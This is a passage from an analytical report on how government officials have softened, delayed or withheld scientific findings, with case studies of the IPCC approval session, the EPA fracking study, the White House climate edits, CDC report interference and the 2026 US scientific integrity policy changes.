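The debate over past carbon dioxide emissions shows what the delegates in Berlin could have done. The draft concentrated on the years 1990 to 2019. India, supported by China, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to include the earlier period as well. The years 1850 to 1989 accounted for 58% of cumulative emissions, and 1990 to 2019 for 42%. New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed that emissions had accelerated in the later period. The authors confirmed that both figures were accurate but warned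 that they would lengthen the text, and the delegates kept both. The two cases differ, though, because a second percentage is easier to fit in than a second set of charts, and the Paris negotiations were long over by the time of the emissions debate.

Another change is harder to classify as softening, because it made a finding less prominent but more specific. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the words "carbon dioxide" and "methane" from brackets in a sentence on greenhouse gases and warming. A huddle agreed to remove the brackets and give the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote.

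The authors kept control of the confidence labels. When Ecuador questioned the label "high confidence" on a sentence about the pace of recent warming, the IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded delegates that such labels were the authors' responsibility. India wanted to delete the whole sentence. The sentence stayed, but "global surface temperature", the term used in the underlying report, replaced "global warming".

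Delegates could therefore argue about whether a finding appeared, where it appeared, and how it was worded, but not about how sure the scientists were. Few government departments have a rule like this, though it would be easy to copy.

The session also showed how line-by-line approval can overrun and leave some delegates out. More than 650 people from 135 countries had registered. Delegates worked until two on Thursday morning, then more or less continuously from Friday until Sunday evening, two days after the meeting should have ended. By Saturday night many, including many from developing countries, had left because they couldn't change their travel plans. One delegate, close to tears, said that "the inclusive process is not happening". Consensus among the delegates who are able to stay is weaker than consensus among all the governments, and readers can't tell from the approved text which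 of the two it had.

The Bulletin is also limited as evidence because it reports plenary debates, and delegates settled some of the hardest wording in huddles. A researcher can see which governments disliked the mention of methane and what wording came back to the plenary, but not who gave way or why.

### Clearance in a US agency

When a US agency clears a text internally, the people who can change it are mostly the author's superiors, and no foreign delegation or newsletter reporter is watching. The author therefore depends on rules about what those superiors may do.

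The Department of Commerce bars public affairs staff from altering the science and gives authors a way to create a record of rejections and changes. If a manager rejects a text or changes it without giving a reason, the author can ask for one and should get it within two business days. Authors can appeal on scientific accuracy to the senior career employee in their unit or that person's delegate, whose ruling is due within two business days of a complete application.

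Only employees, not members of the public, have these rights, and the appeal covers changes that affect scientific accuracy. Cutting the 40% figure from a press release leaves every remaining sentence accurate. An author could argue that the release now misleads, but a manager could reply that press releases are always selective.

Scientific integrity policies can help by specifying both a prohibited act and its motive. In a memorandum of 27 January 2021, President Biden wrote that scientific findings "should never be distorted or influenced by political considerations". Agencies then wrote the principle into their own rules. The Department of the Interior (2024) prohibited anyone from suppressing, delaying or altering findings because of "inappropriate political influence". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2024), part of the Department of Commerce, applied its policy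 to political appointees as well as career staff.

There were good reasons to doubt that such language was enough. Two legal groups that work on behalf of scientists, the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (CSLDF) and the Sabin Center (2021), told the White House that integrity policies had so far failed to prevent widespread violations. CSLDF (2024) later praised the definition of scientific integrity in NOAA's policy but criticised the lack of consequences for violating the policy. In a House speech in the Congressional Record (2025), a member who counted "well over 150 reported attacks on science" in the first Trump term conceded that administrations of both parties may have violated scientific integrity.

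### The order on "gold standard science"

President Trump revoked a Biden order on scientific integrity soon after he took office in 2025. He issued a new one on 23 May, according to AERA's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* (2025). The new order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, reinstated the integrity policies of his first administration and directed agencies to be open about their data and assumptions, acknowledge relevant uncertainties and communicate scientific data accurately.

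A press office that followed those instructions would produce better summaries. For example, an agency that had to acknowledge uncertainty could hardly have left every caveat out of the release on DeepSeek. The order also sets out nine qualities of good science, which NOAA lists for its staff. They include reproducibility, unbiased peer review, the absence of conflicts of interest and the acceptance of negative results as positive outcomes. None of the nine mentions political interference. They mostly cover how scientists work, whereas the earlier policies also covered what officials may do to the results.

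*With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025) called the order's scientific vocabulary a façade for weakening agencies' existing policies. Barbati-Dajches, an analyst at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (2026) that the order had weakened protections across the federal government.

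Practice varied by agency. *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* (Bravender and Reilly, 2025) reported that the EPA dropped its January 2025 policy and returned to one from 2012. The 2012 policy forbade staff, including political appointees, to suppress or alter scientific findings, so an agency could follow the president's order and still keep such a ban. The Department of Justice (2025) adopted a policy that September which treats fully explaining the limitations of any finding as vital. The Department of Energy (2026) forbids its staff to knowingly rely on information that results from scientific misconduct.

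Officials have defended the changes on two grounds. The Department of the Interior claimed in *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (2025) that revisions between 2021 and 2025 had weakened data transparency, scientific rigour and public trust. Andrew Nixon, a health department spokesman, told Scientific American that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lost its integrity policy because of the policy's language on diversity. He said that the Biden administration had "weaponized" the policy and that the health department's own policy would protect the integrity of science. Neither defence explains why an agency would need to drop a ban on political interference.

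### The Commerce Department's revision of August 2026

In August 2025, the Commerce Department sent the White House a 41-page plan for carrying out the order. The department's integrity policy from the last days of the Biden administration stayed in force for another year. The department's *Updates* (2026), a running list of changes to its internal orders, shows a revision of that policy and a new companion order on gold standard science, both dated 19 August 2026. The revision applies to the whole department, including NIST and its AI testing centre.

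The department did not announce the change. It became widely known through NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026), which compared the two versions. The January 2025 text required the department to ensure that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". It also banned interference in scientific work "without scientific justification" and counted "protection from inappropriate influence" among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The revised order contains none of this wording.

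The new definition of scientific integrity is "adherence to professional practice, ethical behavior, and the principles of honesty, objectivity, and transparency". It may be slightly stronger in one respect than the definition NOAA used in 2024, because it makes transparency a principle of integrity rather than a hallmark of it. The Department of Commerce still prohibits both political appointees and scientists from violating scientific integrity.

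Commerce officials still cannot alter findings as they please. An official who changed 40% to 60%, for example, would be falsifying a result. The revision matters more for less blatant cases. Under the old wording, a scientist could complain that an official had cut the 40% figure for political purposes, but now the scientist has to show that cutting it was dishonest or lacked objectivity.

Delay is even harder to challenge, because a report left unpublished for a year doesn't misrepresent anything. The old text covered this case with the word "delayed". The scientist might now appeal to "transparency", but the order doesn't explain what transparency requires or by when.

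The new wording has some justification, because political motives are very hard to prove and a rule about honesty is easier to apply. But the department could have added that rule and kept the ban on politically motivated changes. Even if violations are rarely proven, the ban gives a scientist something to cite when a superior asks for a change.

The department has not publicly made this or any other argument, and neither it nor the Census Bureau answered NPR's requests for comment. The revised order cites the president's order and the White House guidance as its authority. The Department of Commerce says the president's order aims to rebuild public trust through rigorous, transparent and reproducible practices.

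Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the order was "a major change that eliminates the guardrails against political interference". Robert Santos, who directed the bureau under President Biden, also criticized it to NPR, noting that a day earlier the bureau had issued an unsigned report with claims about voting by non-citizens. He thought it "entirely possible" that the department had revised its policy to fit what it had just done. The timing is suggestive, but the order had been due since the president's instructions of 2025, and no document connecting the two events has come to light.

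The revision also changed how the department handles complaints. Bureaus with their own procedures keep them, as long as these don't conflict with the order, and send the department confidential reports twice a year. Elsewhere, complaints go to the scientific integrity officer, a senior employee whom the Secretary appoints and who reports to the Deputy Secretary. The officer has 14 days to decide whether to investigate. If so, the officer picks a committee made up of a chair, a lawyer and three subject experts. The committee has 120 days to investigate and another 30 to report, and the officer then has 7 days to make the final decision.

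A complaint could thus take 171 days, plus the time needed to form the committee. The DeepSeek evaluation reached Congress within days, so even if a scientist won such a complaint, the correction would come long after the summary had influenced its readers.

Another concern is independence, because the officer who chooses the committee and makes the final decision answers to the department's political leadership. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the structure "leaves lots of opportunities to put pressure on staff". The order contains some safeguards. Committee members must disclose conflicts of interest, at least one of the experts should come from another part of the department, and complaints about people who work directly under the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's office go to the Inspector General.

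### A publication deadline in Britain

In its publication protocol for government social research, such as surveys and evaluations of social programmes, the British government tries to limit delay by telling departments to publish the results, whatever they are, within 12 weeks of agreeing the final output.

A deadline, unlike a ban on political motives, can be enforced without proving what an official was thinking. If the final report dates from March and hasn't been published by July, the department is late and has to give a reason or admit that it has none. But the deadline only starts to run once the department agrees that the report is final. A department that dislikes a report can withhold that agreement, ask for another round of revisions and delay publication for months without breaking the rule.

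The protocol was written for social researchers and may not cover laboratory-style tests of AI models, but UK AISI could adopt the same deadline voluntarily. To keep officials from pushing the deadline back, the 12 weeks would have to run from an event they can't postpone, such as the day the last test ends.

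## Cases in which findings were softened or cut

Journalists and congressional investigators have obtained drafts of several US government reports and compared them with the released texts. The best-documented cases come from the administrations of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and they involve four techniques. The examples in the list below are reworded versions of an invented finding that a household filter removed only 40% of the lead from hot water.

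- *Added doubt*: an editor inserts words such as "may" or "potentially" without any new evidence. "The filter may be less effective in hot water."
- *Lost specifics*: a general phrase replaces a number, a place or a cause. "Results varied with conditions."
- *A new headline claim*: an editor places a statement that the scientists' draft did not contain above their findings. "We found no evidence of widespread problems with the filter."
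- *Deletion of a section*: the chapter on hot water disappears.

### The EPA's fracking study

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, extracts oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. In 2009 Congress urged the EPA to study whether fracking was harming drinking water. The agency released a draft assessment on 4 June 2015 and the final version on 13 December 2016.

*EPA's late changes to fracking study downplayed risk of polluted drinking water* (Scheck and Tong, 2016) showed how the study's executive summary and press release changed in the six weeks before the 2015 release. Scheck and Tong had internal drafts, which three people who knew the study confirmed as authentic, and e-mails obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Their article appeared about two weeks before the final version of the study.

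| Date | Text | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2015 | Draft summary | Fracking activities "have contaminated drinking water resources in a variety of documented cases", but the number of documented impacts is "quite low" |
| 12 May | Draft summary | "We did not find evidence of widespread, systemic impacts" |
| 20 May | Draft summary | The EPA "did not find evidence that these mechanisms have led to widespread, systemic impacts" |
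| 3 June | Draft press release, headline | "EPA Identifies Potential Vulnerabilities to Drinking Water from Hydraulic Fracturing Process" |
| 4 June | Published press release, subheading | Fracking activities "have not led to widespread, systemic impacts to drinking water resources"; the assessment also "identifies important vulnerabilities" |
| 13 December 2016 | Press release for the final report, subheading | Fracking activities "can impact drinking water resources under some circumstances" |

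The April draft was already fairly reassuring about the number of cases, but it stated plainly that fracking had contaminated water. In that draft, "quite low" described only the number of cases the EPA had been able to document, whereas the phrase added in May was a claim about the whole country.

How reassuring "did not find evidence" is depends on how thoroughly anyone was able to look. The EPA had wanted to test the water near wells before, during and after fracking, but never reached an agreement with a company to do so. It had identified a little over two dozen cases in which fracking affected water. If investigators could confirm half of all real cases, the total would be about 50. If they could confirm only one in a hundred, it would be about 2,400. Even 2,400 cases would be less than 1% of the roughly 275,000 wells that companies drilled and probably fractured between 2000 and 2013,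 so whether that is "widespread" depends on the definition.

On 12 May, the drafters acknowledged part of this, writing that the small number of cases might mean that harm was rare but might also be due to "other limiting factors". On 20 May, somebody deleted a reminder that a low rate of documented impacts "does not minimize" the effect on people whose water had been harmed.

The press release then went further than the summary by replacing "did not find evidence", a statement about what the EPA knew, with "have not led to", a claim about what happened to the water. The headline of the 3 June draft did not contain the stronger wording, and EPA press staff exchanged many e-mails between 4 and 11 p.m. that day. The next day the agency's science adviser, Thomas Burke, also used the stronger wording with reporters. *EPA scientists criticize agency report that says fracking poses no widespread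 damage* (2016) quotes him as saying that companies carry out fracking "in a way that has not led to widespread systemic impacts".

People outside the agency overstated the finding further. An analyst who advises oil and gas investors told Scheck and Tong that it was "a big deal" for the EPA to say that the technology "causes no widespread, systemic risk". The EPA had written about impacts, not risk, and its release mentioned important vulnerabilities. Within a day of the release, an industry group had compiled television reports that emphasised the lack of impact and largely ignored the vulnerabilities.

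Adding a new headline claim did not require anyone to change a number in the body of the report. The report still listed 457 spills related to fracking in 11 states between 2006 and 2012, of which 324 had reached soil, surface water or groundwater. A reader with time to read several hundred pages could have found the evidence against the claim.

### Who wrote the phrase

Scheck and Tong blamed top EPA officials for the late changes but could not establish who had inserted the phrase or ordered it. On 4 May the EPA had briefed White House advisers and officials from the energy and interior departments. An EPA official wrote afterwards that their questions "mostly focused around being clear on messaging". The phrase was in the draft eight days later. The timing suggests that the briefing may have led to the change, but an agency would also hold such a briefing simply because a big report was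 nearly finished.

Burke and the EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, declined interviews for the investigation. Ken Kopocis, a former senior official in the agency's water office, defended the phrase, arguing that scientists working with incomplete information have to use some judgment in drawing conclusions. He also said the White House commonly joins such meetings because other agencies need to know what is coming.

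*EPA reverses course, highlights fracking contamination of drinking water* (Scheck and Tong, 2016) reports that when the final report came out, Burke confirmed the meetings with the president's advisers but said the wording had been based on the available science. He said that scientists had "put that language in the draft report" and that scientists had also decided to take it out.

The drafts do not contradict his answer, because they don't show who wrote the phrase. Scientists could have written it on their own initiative or after a conversation about messaging, and his answer is consistent with both. But it does not explain why the press release made a firmer claim than the summary the scientists had supposedly written.

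There is also a more ordinary explanation. Thomas Young, an engineering professor on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, thought the phrase misleading, but he understood the pressure to produce a conclusion. Few people want to spend millions of dollars, he said, on a study that ends by calling for more study. (The final bill was $29 million.)

### The advisory board's objection and the final report

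The Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who review the EPA's science, delivered its report on the draft on 11 August 2016, according to EPA's *Assessment of the Potential Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas*. Ballotpedia's *Did the EPA change its conclusion on the impacts of fracking* quotes the board's central criticism, that the EPA "did not support quantitatively its conclusion". The board also complained that the agency had not defined "systemic" or "widespread", or said whether it meant local or regional impacts.

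The board also wrote that the major findings in the executive summary "appear inconsistent with the observations, data, and levels of uncertainty" in the body of the report. *In Scathing Review, EPA's Science Advisors Tell Agency Not to Downplay Fracking-Related*, published by DeSmog, an outlet critical of the oil and gas industry, notes that 26 of the 30 panelists signed the letter. McCarthy pointed out that the four dissenters had ties to the industry. An official of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, thought that testimony from landowners had swayed the board.

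The EPA dropped the phrase "widespread, systemic", though it could have satisfied the board with a definition and some figures. Burke told reporters that the phrase "could not be quantitatively supported", citing "significant data gaps", according to E&E News' *EPA study cites problems, drops ‘widespread, systemic’ phrase*. He added that the phrase had not communicated the report's findings.

The final report also covered Dimock, Pennsylvania; Parker County, Texas; and Pavillion, Wyoming, which the draft had left out. The EPA had started investigating complaints of contaminated water in all three places and then abandoned the work. In Dimock, it tested the wells of 64 homes in 2012 and concluded that the contaminant levels did not require it to act. Another federal agency reviewed the same data in 2016 and found chemicals at levels that could affect health in 27 of the homes. Leaving these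 places out of the draft had made it easier to write that the evidence did not point to widespread harm.

The phrase may still have been true. Outside researchers described most of the known problems as "episodic, rather than systemic" in Resources' *Understanding EPA's Final Report on Hydraulic Fracturing*. The American Petroleum Institute called the reversal "beyond absurd". The EPA's mistake was to give more prominence to a conclusion that it couldn't support with numbers than to the findings that it could.

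The corrected press release, issued 18 months after the original headlines, was still weaker than the first draft. It said only that fracking activities "can impact" water, while the April draft said that they "have contaminated" it. The final report concluded that these activities can affect drinking water and have done so.

### White House edits to climate reports

The fracking study had one prominent change, while the climate documents of 2002 and 2003 had hundreds of small ones, most of which added doubt.

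The editors worked at the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which coordinates environmental policy. Its chief of staff, Philip Cooney, was a lawyer who had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, where he led the climate team. The main document they edited was the Climate Change Science Program's *Strategic Plan*, published in July 2003, which set the direction of federal climate research.

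According to the House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007), Cooney and a colleague, Bryan Hannegan, made at least 294 edits to drafts of the plan in four rounds. The committee classed 181 of them as exaggerating or emphasising scientific uncertainty and 113 as playing down the human role in warming. The figure leaves out edits to the other climate documents that CEQ revised. It also counts all the edits the White House requested, whether or not they were published. The committee found that "dozens" of the edits in each category reached the published plan, but gave no exact number.

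Most of the quoted edits changed only a few words. Cooney changed "Warming temperatures will also affect Arctic land areas" to "may also affect". Where the draft said that recent warming "has been linked to" effects such as coral bleaching, he wrote that it "has been indicated as potentially linked". The draft also said that climate models had "demonstrated" a pattern, and the edited version said only that they "indicated" it.

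CEQ also cut "human-induced" from the plan's definition of mitigation and changed potentially "severe" effects to "significant (positive or negative)" ones. It deleted nine references to the National Assessment, a 2000 study of how climate change could affect the United States. Cooney testified that he had believed a legal settlement barred the administration from mentioning the study. A White House science official had told him in March 2003 that the plaintiffs had withdrawn the lawsuit without any agreement.

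Rick Piltz, a senior associate at the climate programme, resigned over what he saw as political interference and testified to the committee in January 2007. He argued that the edits, taken together, made the science in an already cautious draft seem more uncertain. Each edit on its own looks like a matter of style, so an author who objected to one might well have seemed pedantic.

### What the White House's defenders said

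The committee's inquiry began in July 2006 under a Republican chairman, Tom Davis, who became the senior minority member after the Democrats won the House. He rejected the majority's conclusions in *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (Davis, 2007). The committee adopted its report on a party-line vote (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 2007).

Davis argued mainly that a scientist had made the final decisions. James Mahoney, a meteorologist who directed the climate programme, wrote in 2005 that he had "final authority over the editorial process" and had accepted some edits and rejected others. CEQ was one of many bodies that commented on the plan. Davis also objected that the majority had not asked independent scientists to assess the edits and had relied on Piltz, who was not a scientist.

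The last objection is a fair criticism of the count, because whether an edit exaggerates uncertainty depends on how certain the science was, and a committee's staff are not the best judges of that. Davis defended the Arctic edit by arguing that "will" was misleading because no future effect of climate change had been proven. The draft would have been easier to defend if it had given a probability, because "may" covers anything from 1% to 99%.

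The argument about Mahoney is weaker. In November 2002, he and a colleague sent Cooney a memorandum about another document, the programme's annual report to Congress. CEQ had proposed about 110 revisions, and the scientists accepted nearly 90, almost all word for word. They objected to some of the rest. For example, Cooney had written that better climate models could provide information on ecosystems "in the long run", and they replied that research was already providing it. The phrase appeared in the published report anyway. Mahoney may formally have had the final say, but here he approved a sentence that he had told the White House was wrong.

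Cooney and CEQ's chairman, James Connaughton, also maintained that the edits were in line with a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences. This claim has some support for the edits on human health. The academy had described the study of climate and health as "in its infancy", and Cooney cited that as his reason for cutting statements on the subject. But he also deleted from an EPA draft a quotation of the report's opening sentence, which said that greenhouse gases were accumulating "as a result of human activities".

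Political appointees at the Commerce Department later made similar changes to testimony by Thomas Karl, the director of the National Climatic Data Center. In July 2006 one of them replaced "global warming is playing some role" in increased hurricane activity with "climate change may play some role". Another added, after a sentence on the correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, that "a specific cause and effect relationship cannot be assumed". This is correct about correlations but was misleading as a summary of the science, because climatologists had much other evidence about the cause.

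### The missing climate section of 2003

Cooney crossed out the academy's sentence in a draft of the EPA's *Report on the Environment*, which was meant to be the first national picture of the state of the environment. He wrote instead that "some activities" emit gases that "may affect" the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation. He also deleted the statement that climate change has global consequences for health and the environment, and added a reference to a paper, partly funded by the American Petroleum Institute, that disputed that the twentieth century had been unusually warm.

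In March 2003 an official at the White House budget office told Cooney by e-mail that the information in the climate section was generally not new, but added, "I suspect this will generate negative press coverage".

In April Cooney sent the EPA his edits with the note "These changes must be made". He later testified that the language was mandatory but not an order, and that he had only wanted the EPA to stop ignoring CEQ's comments. The budget office told the EPA that "no further changes may be made".

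EPA staff set out three options for their administrator, Christine Todd Whitman:

1. *Accept the edits.* This was the easiest course, but scientists would criticise the EPA severely for "poorly representing the science".
2. *Remove the section.* This would leave little for critics to attack, although some would attack the omission itself.
3. *Refuse the edits and negotiate.* Only this could produce a credible section, but it might antagonise the White House and would probably fail.

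Whitman chose to remove the section on climate change from the EPA's draft report, which went out for public comment in June 2003. By the end of 2007, the EPA had still not published a final version.

Davis stressed that the decision was Whitman's. Connaughton testified that he would have been content to put the scientists in a room to reconcile the comments, but that Whitman had a better idea, which was to refer the public to a detailed climate document the government had just produced with the help of 1,300 scientists. He called it "a perfect solution". CEQ had also edited that document, which makes his account less persuasive.

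Whitman decided to remove the section after her staff judged that they probably could not negotiate an agreed text, which left her to choose between a section they considered inaccurate and no section. Removing it at least kept the EPA from publishing claims that its scientists did not accept. The agency could have added a note to the report disclosing that it had removed a section and why.

The EPA also dropped climate change from its annual report on air quality. In August 2002 Cooney asked why the report mentioned the subject at all, and the next day he told colleagues that the EPA had agreed to leave it out. The stated reasons were reasonable enough, since other government reports covered climate change and this one was about a different group of pollutants. But the edition on air quality in 2000 had contained a section called "Global Warming & Climate Change", so a reader could have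 found the deletion without a leaked draft by comparing the two tables of contents. An EPA official had agreed to write talking points marked "IF ASKED" for questions about the omission.

### Appointees and the CDC's weekly reports

The CDC publishes much of its urgent research in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. Until 2020, officials outside the agency did not see drafts or take part in editing. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, described in October 2022 how that separation ended.

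In May 2020 Alex Azar, the health secretary, was unhappy with a weekly report on the government's early response to Covid-19. Two former CDC officials recalled him warning that if the agency "would not get in line", his department would take over approving such reports. The CDC kept its review process but began sending summaries of forthcoming reports to political appointees, including Michael Caputo, the department's head of public affairs, and his adviser Paul Alexander.

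The subcommittee found that health department officials had tried to alter, rebut or delay at least 19 CDC reports, and judged that they had succeeded in altering or delaying at least five. Its list includes seven reports with a changed title or a late release, although a report can be late for reasons other than interference. The table gives the outcome of some attempts.

| Target | What the appointees got | What they did not get |
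|---|---|---|
| Report on how the virus first spread in the US | A new title containing the words "Limited Early Spread" | Praise for the administration's "strong mitigation and containment measures" |
| Alert to doctors about a dangerous syndrome in children | A delay of about a day | A change to the patients' test results after release |
| Report on prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine | Publication on 4 September instead of 30 June | Cancellation, or a published rebuttal |
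| Report on an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia | A reworded opening sentence and a two-day delay | A published rebuttal |
| All future weekly reports | Nothing | A halt until Alexander had read and "tweaked" each one |

The CDC's article on hydroxychloroquine came out 66 days late, the longest of the delays. Caputo and Alexander had championed the drug as a treatment for the coronavirus. The CDC's authors found that prescriptions had risen 80-fold between March 2019 and March 2020, despite a lack of data showing that the drug worked. In an e-mail to Caputo, Alexander asked whether this was "the article we were shelving".

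The Georgia report is the clearest case of an edit to the text. Charlotte Kent, the editor-in-chief, told Alexander that her staff had "reframed" the opening sentence in response to comments from him and from the CDC's leadership. The new version removed the mention of schools and universities. The report kept its data on the outbreak, so strictly speaking it did not lose a finding, but it lost the sentence explaining why an outbreak among children at a camp might matter to readers a few weeks before the school year began.

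The report appeared about 15 minutes after the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, finished testifying to the subcommittee on 31 July. Kent attributed the delay to his testimony. Redfield said he did not really remember the reason but did not think his testimony had anything to do with it.

On 8 August Alexander demanded by e-mail that the CDC stop all its weekly reports until he could approve them. Christine Casey, another editor, was so alarmed that she telephoned Kent's superior, Michael Iademarco, at about two in the morning. She told investigators that Iademarco later instructed her to delete the e-mail and that she understood the instruction to come from Redfield. She deleted it after printing a copy. Iademarco did not recall telling her to delete it, and Redfield denied giving the instruction, saying he had only told staff to ignore Alexander's e-mails.

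According to The Boston Globe (2021), Alexander wrote to Caputo on 9 September about two wording changes that he credited to his own pressure and called a "small victory". The same day, a Politico reporter contacted the health department about Alexander. The CDC took him off the mailing list two days later, and he left the department within a week. Caputo went on medical leave.

That December, PBS's *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread* reported that the department denied any political interference. Steve Scalise, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, claimed in the House Oversight Committee's *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (2020) that there was "zero evidence of actual interference". Kent's e-mail about the reworded sentence makes that hard to accept. But CDC officials told the subcommittee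 that the weekly reports had kept their scientific integrity. All 19 reports eventually came out, unlike a CDC vaccine study that officials blocked in 2026.

The CDC's staff may have done better than the climate programme's because they had an established rule to point to and editors willing to enforce it. Kent had threatened in a meeting to resign publicly if the interference went on, according to a former colleague who heard her.

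### What the cases have in common

In all of these cases the changes came late and mostly from people who had not done the research. In the fracking study and the CDC's reports, the known wording changes were in the parts that most people read: a summary, a title, an opening sentence, a press release. The edits to the climate plan were scattered through a document of more than 330 pages. Nobody appears to have falsified a measurement, and many of the changes, taken individually, could pass for ordinary editing.

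The defences were also similar. Burke said that scientists had written and removed the phrase on fracking, Davis that a scientist had approved the climate plan, and the CDC's officials that their science was sound. Such statements can be true without settling the question, because a scientist may approve a sentence under pressure or simply to get a report published. Mahoney's memorandum is informative because it records what he thought before he gave his approval.

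These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often governments soften findings, because the way they came to light biases the sample. Each needed someone with access to the drafts and a reason to look. Democratic majorities in the House produced the reports on the climate edits and the CDC while investigating Republican administrations. A president whose party controls Congress is less likely to face such an inquiry, and a dull subject may never attract one. All three cases are also American, probably more because of the powers of congressional committees and the Freedom of Information Act than because other governments are more honest.

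The sample also over-represents officials who were careless enough to put their requests in writing, since an official who made the same requests by telephone might have left no record. In May 2003, Cooney forwarded the news that the EPA was dropping its climate section and added, "Please do not discuss by e-mail." Investigators know about this request because he sent it by e-mail. Alexander's demand to stop the weekly reports survived on paper because Casey printed it.

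Survey results suggest that many cases go unrecorded. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Holds Hearing on Political Influence on Government Climate Change Scientists* describes results that the Union of Concerned Scientists presented in January 2007. In the survey, 150 federal climate scientists said they had personally experienced political interference in the previous five years, and they reported at least 435 incidents in all. Few of these can have received as much scrutiny as Cooney's edits. But the scientists decided for themselves what counted as interference, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

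A hostile committee may also introduce the opposite bias by classifying a harmless correction as interference, as Davis believed had happened with some of the 294 edits. Nobody has counted the summaries that went through the same kinds of review with every finding intact, so even a complete list of the bad edits would not show what share of summaries were affected.

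## Cases in which a report was delayed, shortened or never released

Journalists could show how the EPA's fracking summary had changed because they had both the drafts and the published text. When officials withhold a report, there may be no published text, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The table lists four signs of withholding, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What an outsider learns | Innocent explanation |
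|---|---|---|
| A missed date | The agency planned to publish and did not | The work overran, or a reviewer found an error |
| A rejection letter | Somebody decided against publication, and when | The paper was weak |
| A gap in a series | A regular report did not appear | The agency changed its schedule or lost its funding |
| A fuller version that surfaces later | Which passages the released text lacks | The cuts protected private or secret information, or the fuller version was a rough draft |

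A missing report is easiest to notice when it belongs to a frequent series. Early in President Trump's second term, a "pause" on communications held back the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* for the first time in the agency's history, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations minority (2025). Readers cannot notice the absence of a one-off evaluation that nobody has announced, which is one reason it is hard to tell how much US work on AI models remains unpublished.

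### The CDC's vaccine study

The CDC had scheduled a study of the 2025–26 Covid-19 vaccines for the weekly report of 19 March 2026. CIDRAP News' *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy* reports that the acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, delayed the study over concerns about its method after it had cleared the agency's scientific review. The weekly report had published a flu vaccine study using the same method a week earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

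IBTimes UK's *Leaked CDC Report Reveals RFK Jr Officials Blocked Flagship Medical Journal* (2026) reports that CDC scientists then presented the method in late March, at Bhattacharya's request, and explained why the alternatives were less efficient. It adds that he met the study's authors after the delay became public in April, that they refused to change the method, and that they received a formal rejection letter from the journal on 21 April.

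The health department gave two accounts of the decision. Before the rejection, its spokesman Andrew Nixon said that CDC leaders routinely flag concerns about papers and that Bhattacharya had done so here. The day after the letter, Nixon attributed the concerns to the journal's "editorial assessment" (Goodman, 2026, *HHS rejects publication of study showing Covid-19 vaccines prevent hospitalizations, ER visits*). Bhattacharya then defended the decision as his own, writing in a newspaper article that it "falls squarely within the CDC director's responsibilities" (quoted in Washington Examiner, 2026, *CDC head Jay Bhattacharya hits back at critics*). Both accounts could be true if the editors acted on his objection, but that would hardly be an ordinary editorial decision.

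It was unusual for the CDC to stop a report after scientific clearance and editorial review. Michael Iademarco, who oversaw the journal from 2014 to 2022, including during the 2020 disputes with political appointees, could not recall it happening. Deb Houry, the agency's chief medical officer until August 2025, said she had "very rarely" rejected a paper so late, which suggests that it had happened before.

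### How the test-negative design works

The disputed method is known as the test-negative design. Wiegand, Chickery and colleagues (2026), in *Interim Estimated Effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines in Adults*, used records from 179 hospitals and 253 emergency departments and urgent care clinics in seven states. They picked out adults without immune problems who had symptoms like those of Covid-19 and had taken a test for the virus between September and December 2025. Patients who tested positive were the "cases" and those who tested negative were the "controls". The estimated effectiveness of the vaccine is then

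1 − (odds of vaccination among cases ÷ odds of vaccination among controls)

Of the 1,022 cases in hospital, 60 had received that season's vaccine and 962 had not. Of the 25,051 controls, 3,080 had received it and 21,971 had not. The raw estimate is therefore 1 − (60/962)/(3,080/21,971), or about 56%. Adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, date and region, it was 55% (95% interval 41% to 66%). For visits to emergency departments and urgent care, adjustment lowered the estimate from 58% to 50% (42% to 57%).

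The comparison group was people who had not received the 2025–26 dose, regardless of earlier vaccinations. The figures therefore measure the extra protection from one more dose in a population that already had a lot of immunity.

The controls show how common vaccination is among people who seek care. Suppose vaccinated people are twice as likely as others to go to hospital when they fall ill. That doubles the number of vaccinated patients among both the cases and the controls, so the ratio between the two odds stays the same. The same difference would bias a study that compared hospital patients with people at home.

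The method goes wrong if the two groups differ in some way that affects Covid-19 but not other illnesses. Let E be the true effectiveness of the vaccine, and suppose that vaccinated people would have had k times the risk of the others if they had skipped the dose. The study then gives an estimate of

1 − k(1 − E)

If E is 60% and k is 1, the estimate is correctly 60%. If the unvaccinated group has more immunity from recent infections, k might be 1.25, and the estimate falls to 50%. If vaccinated people more often take antiviral drugs that keep them out of hospital, k might be 0.8, and the estimate rises to 68%. These values of k are invented, but they show that the error can go in either direction.

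### The objection and the scientists' answer

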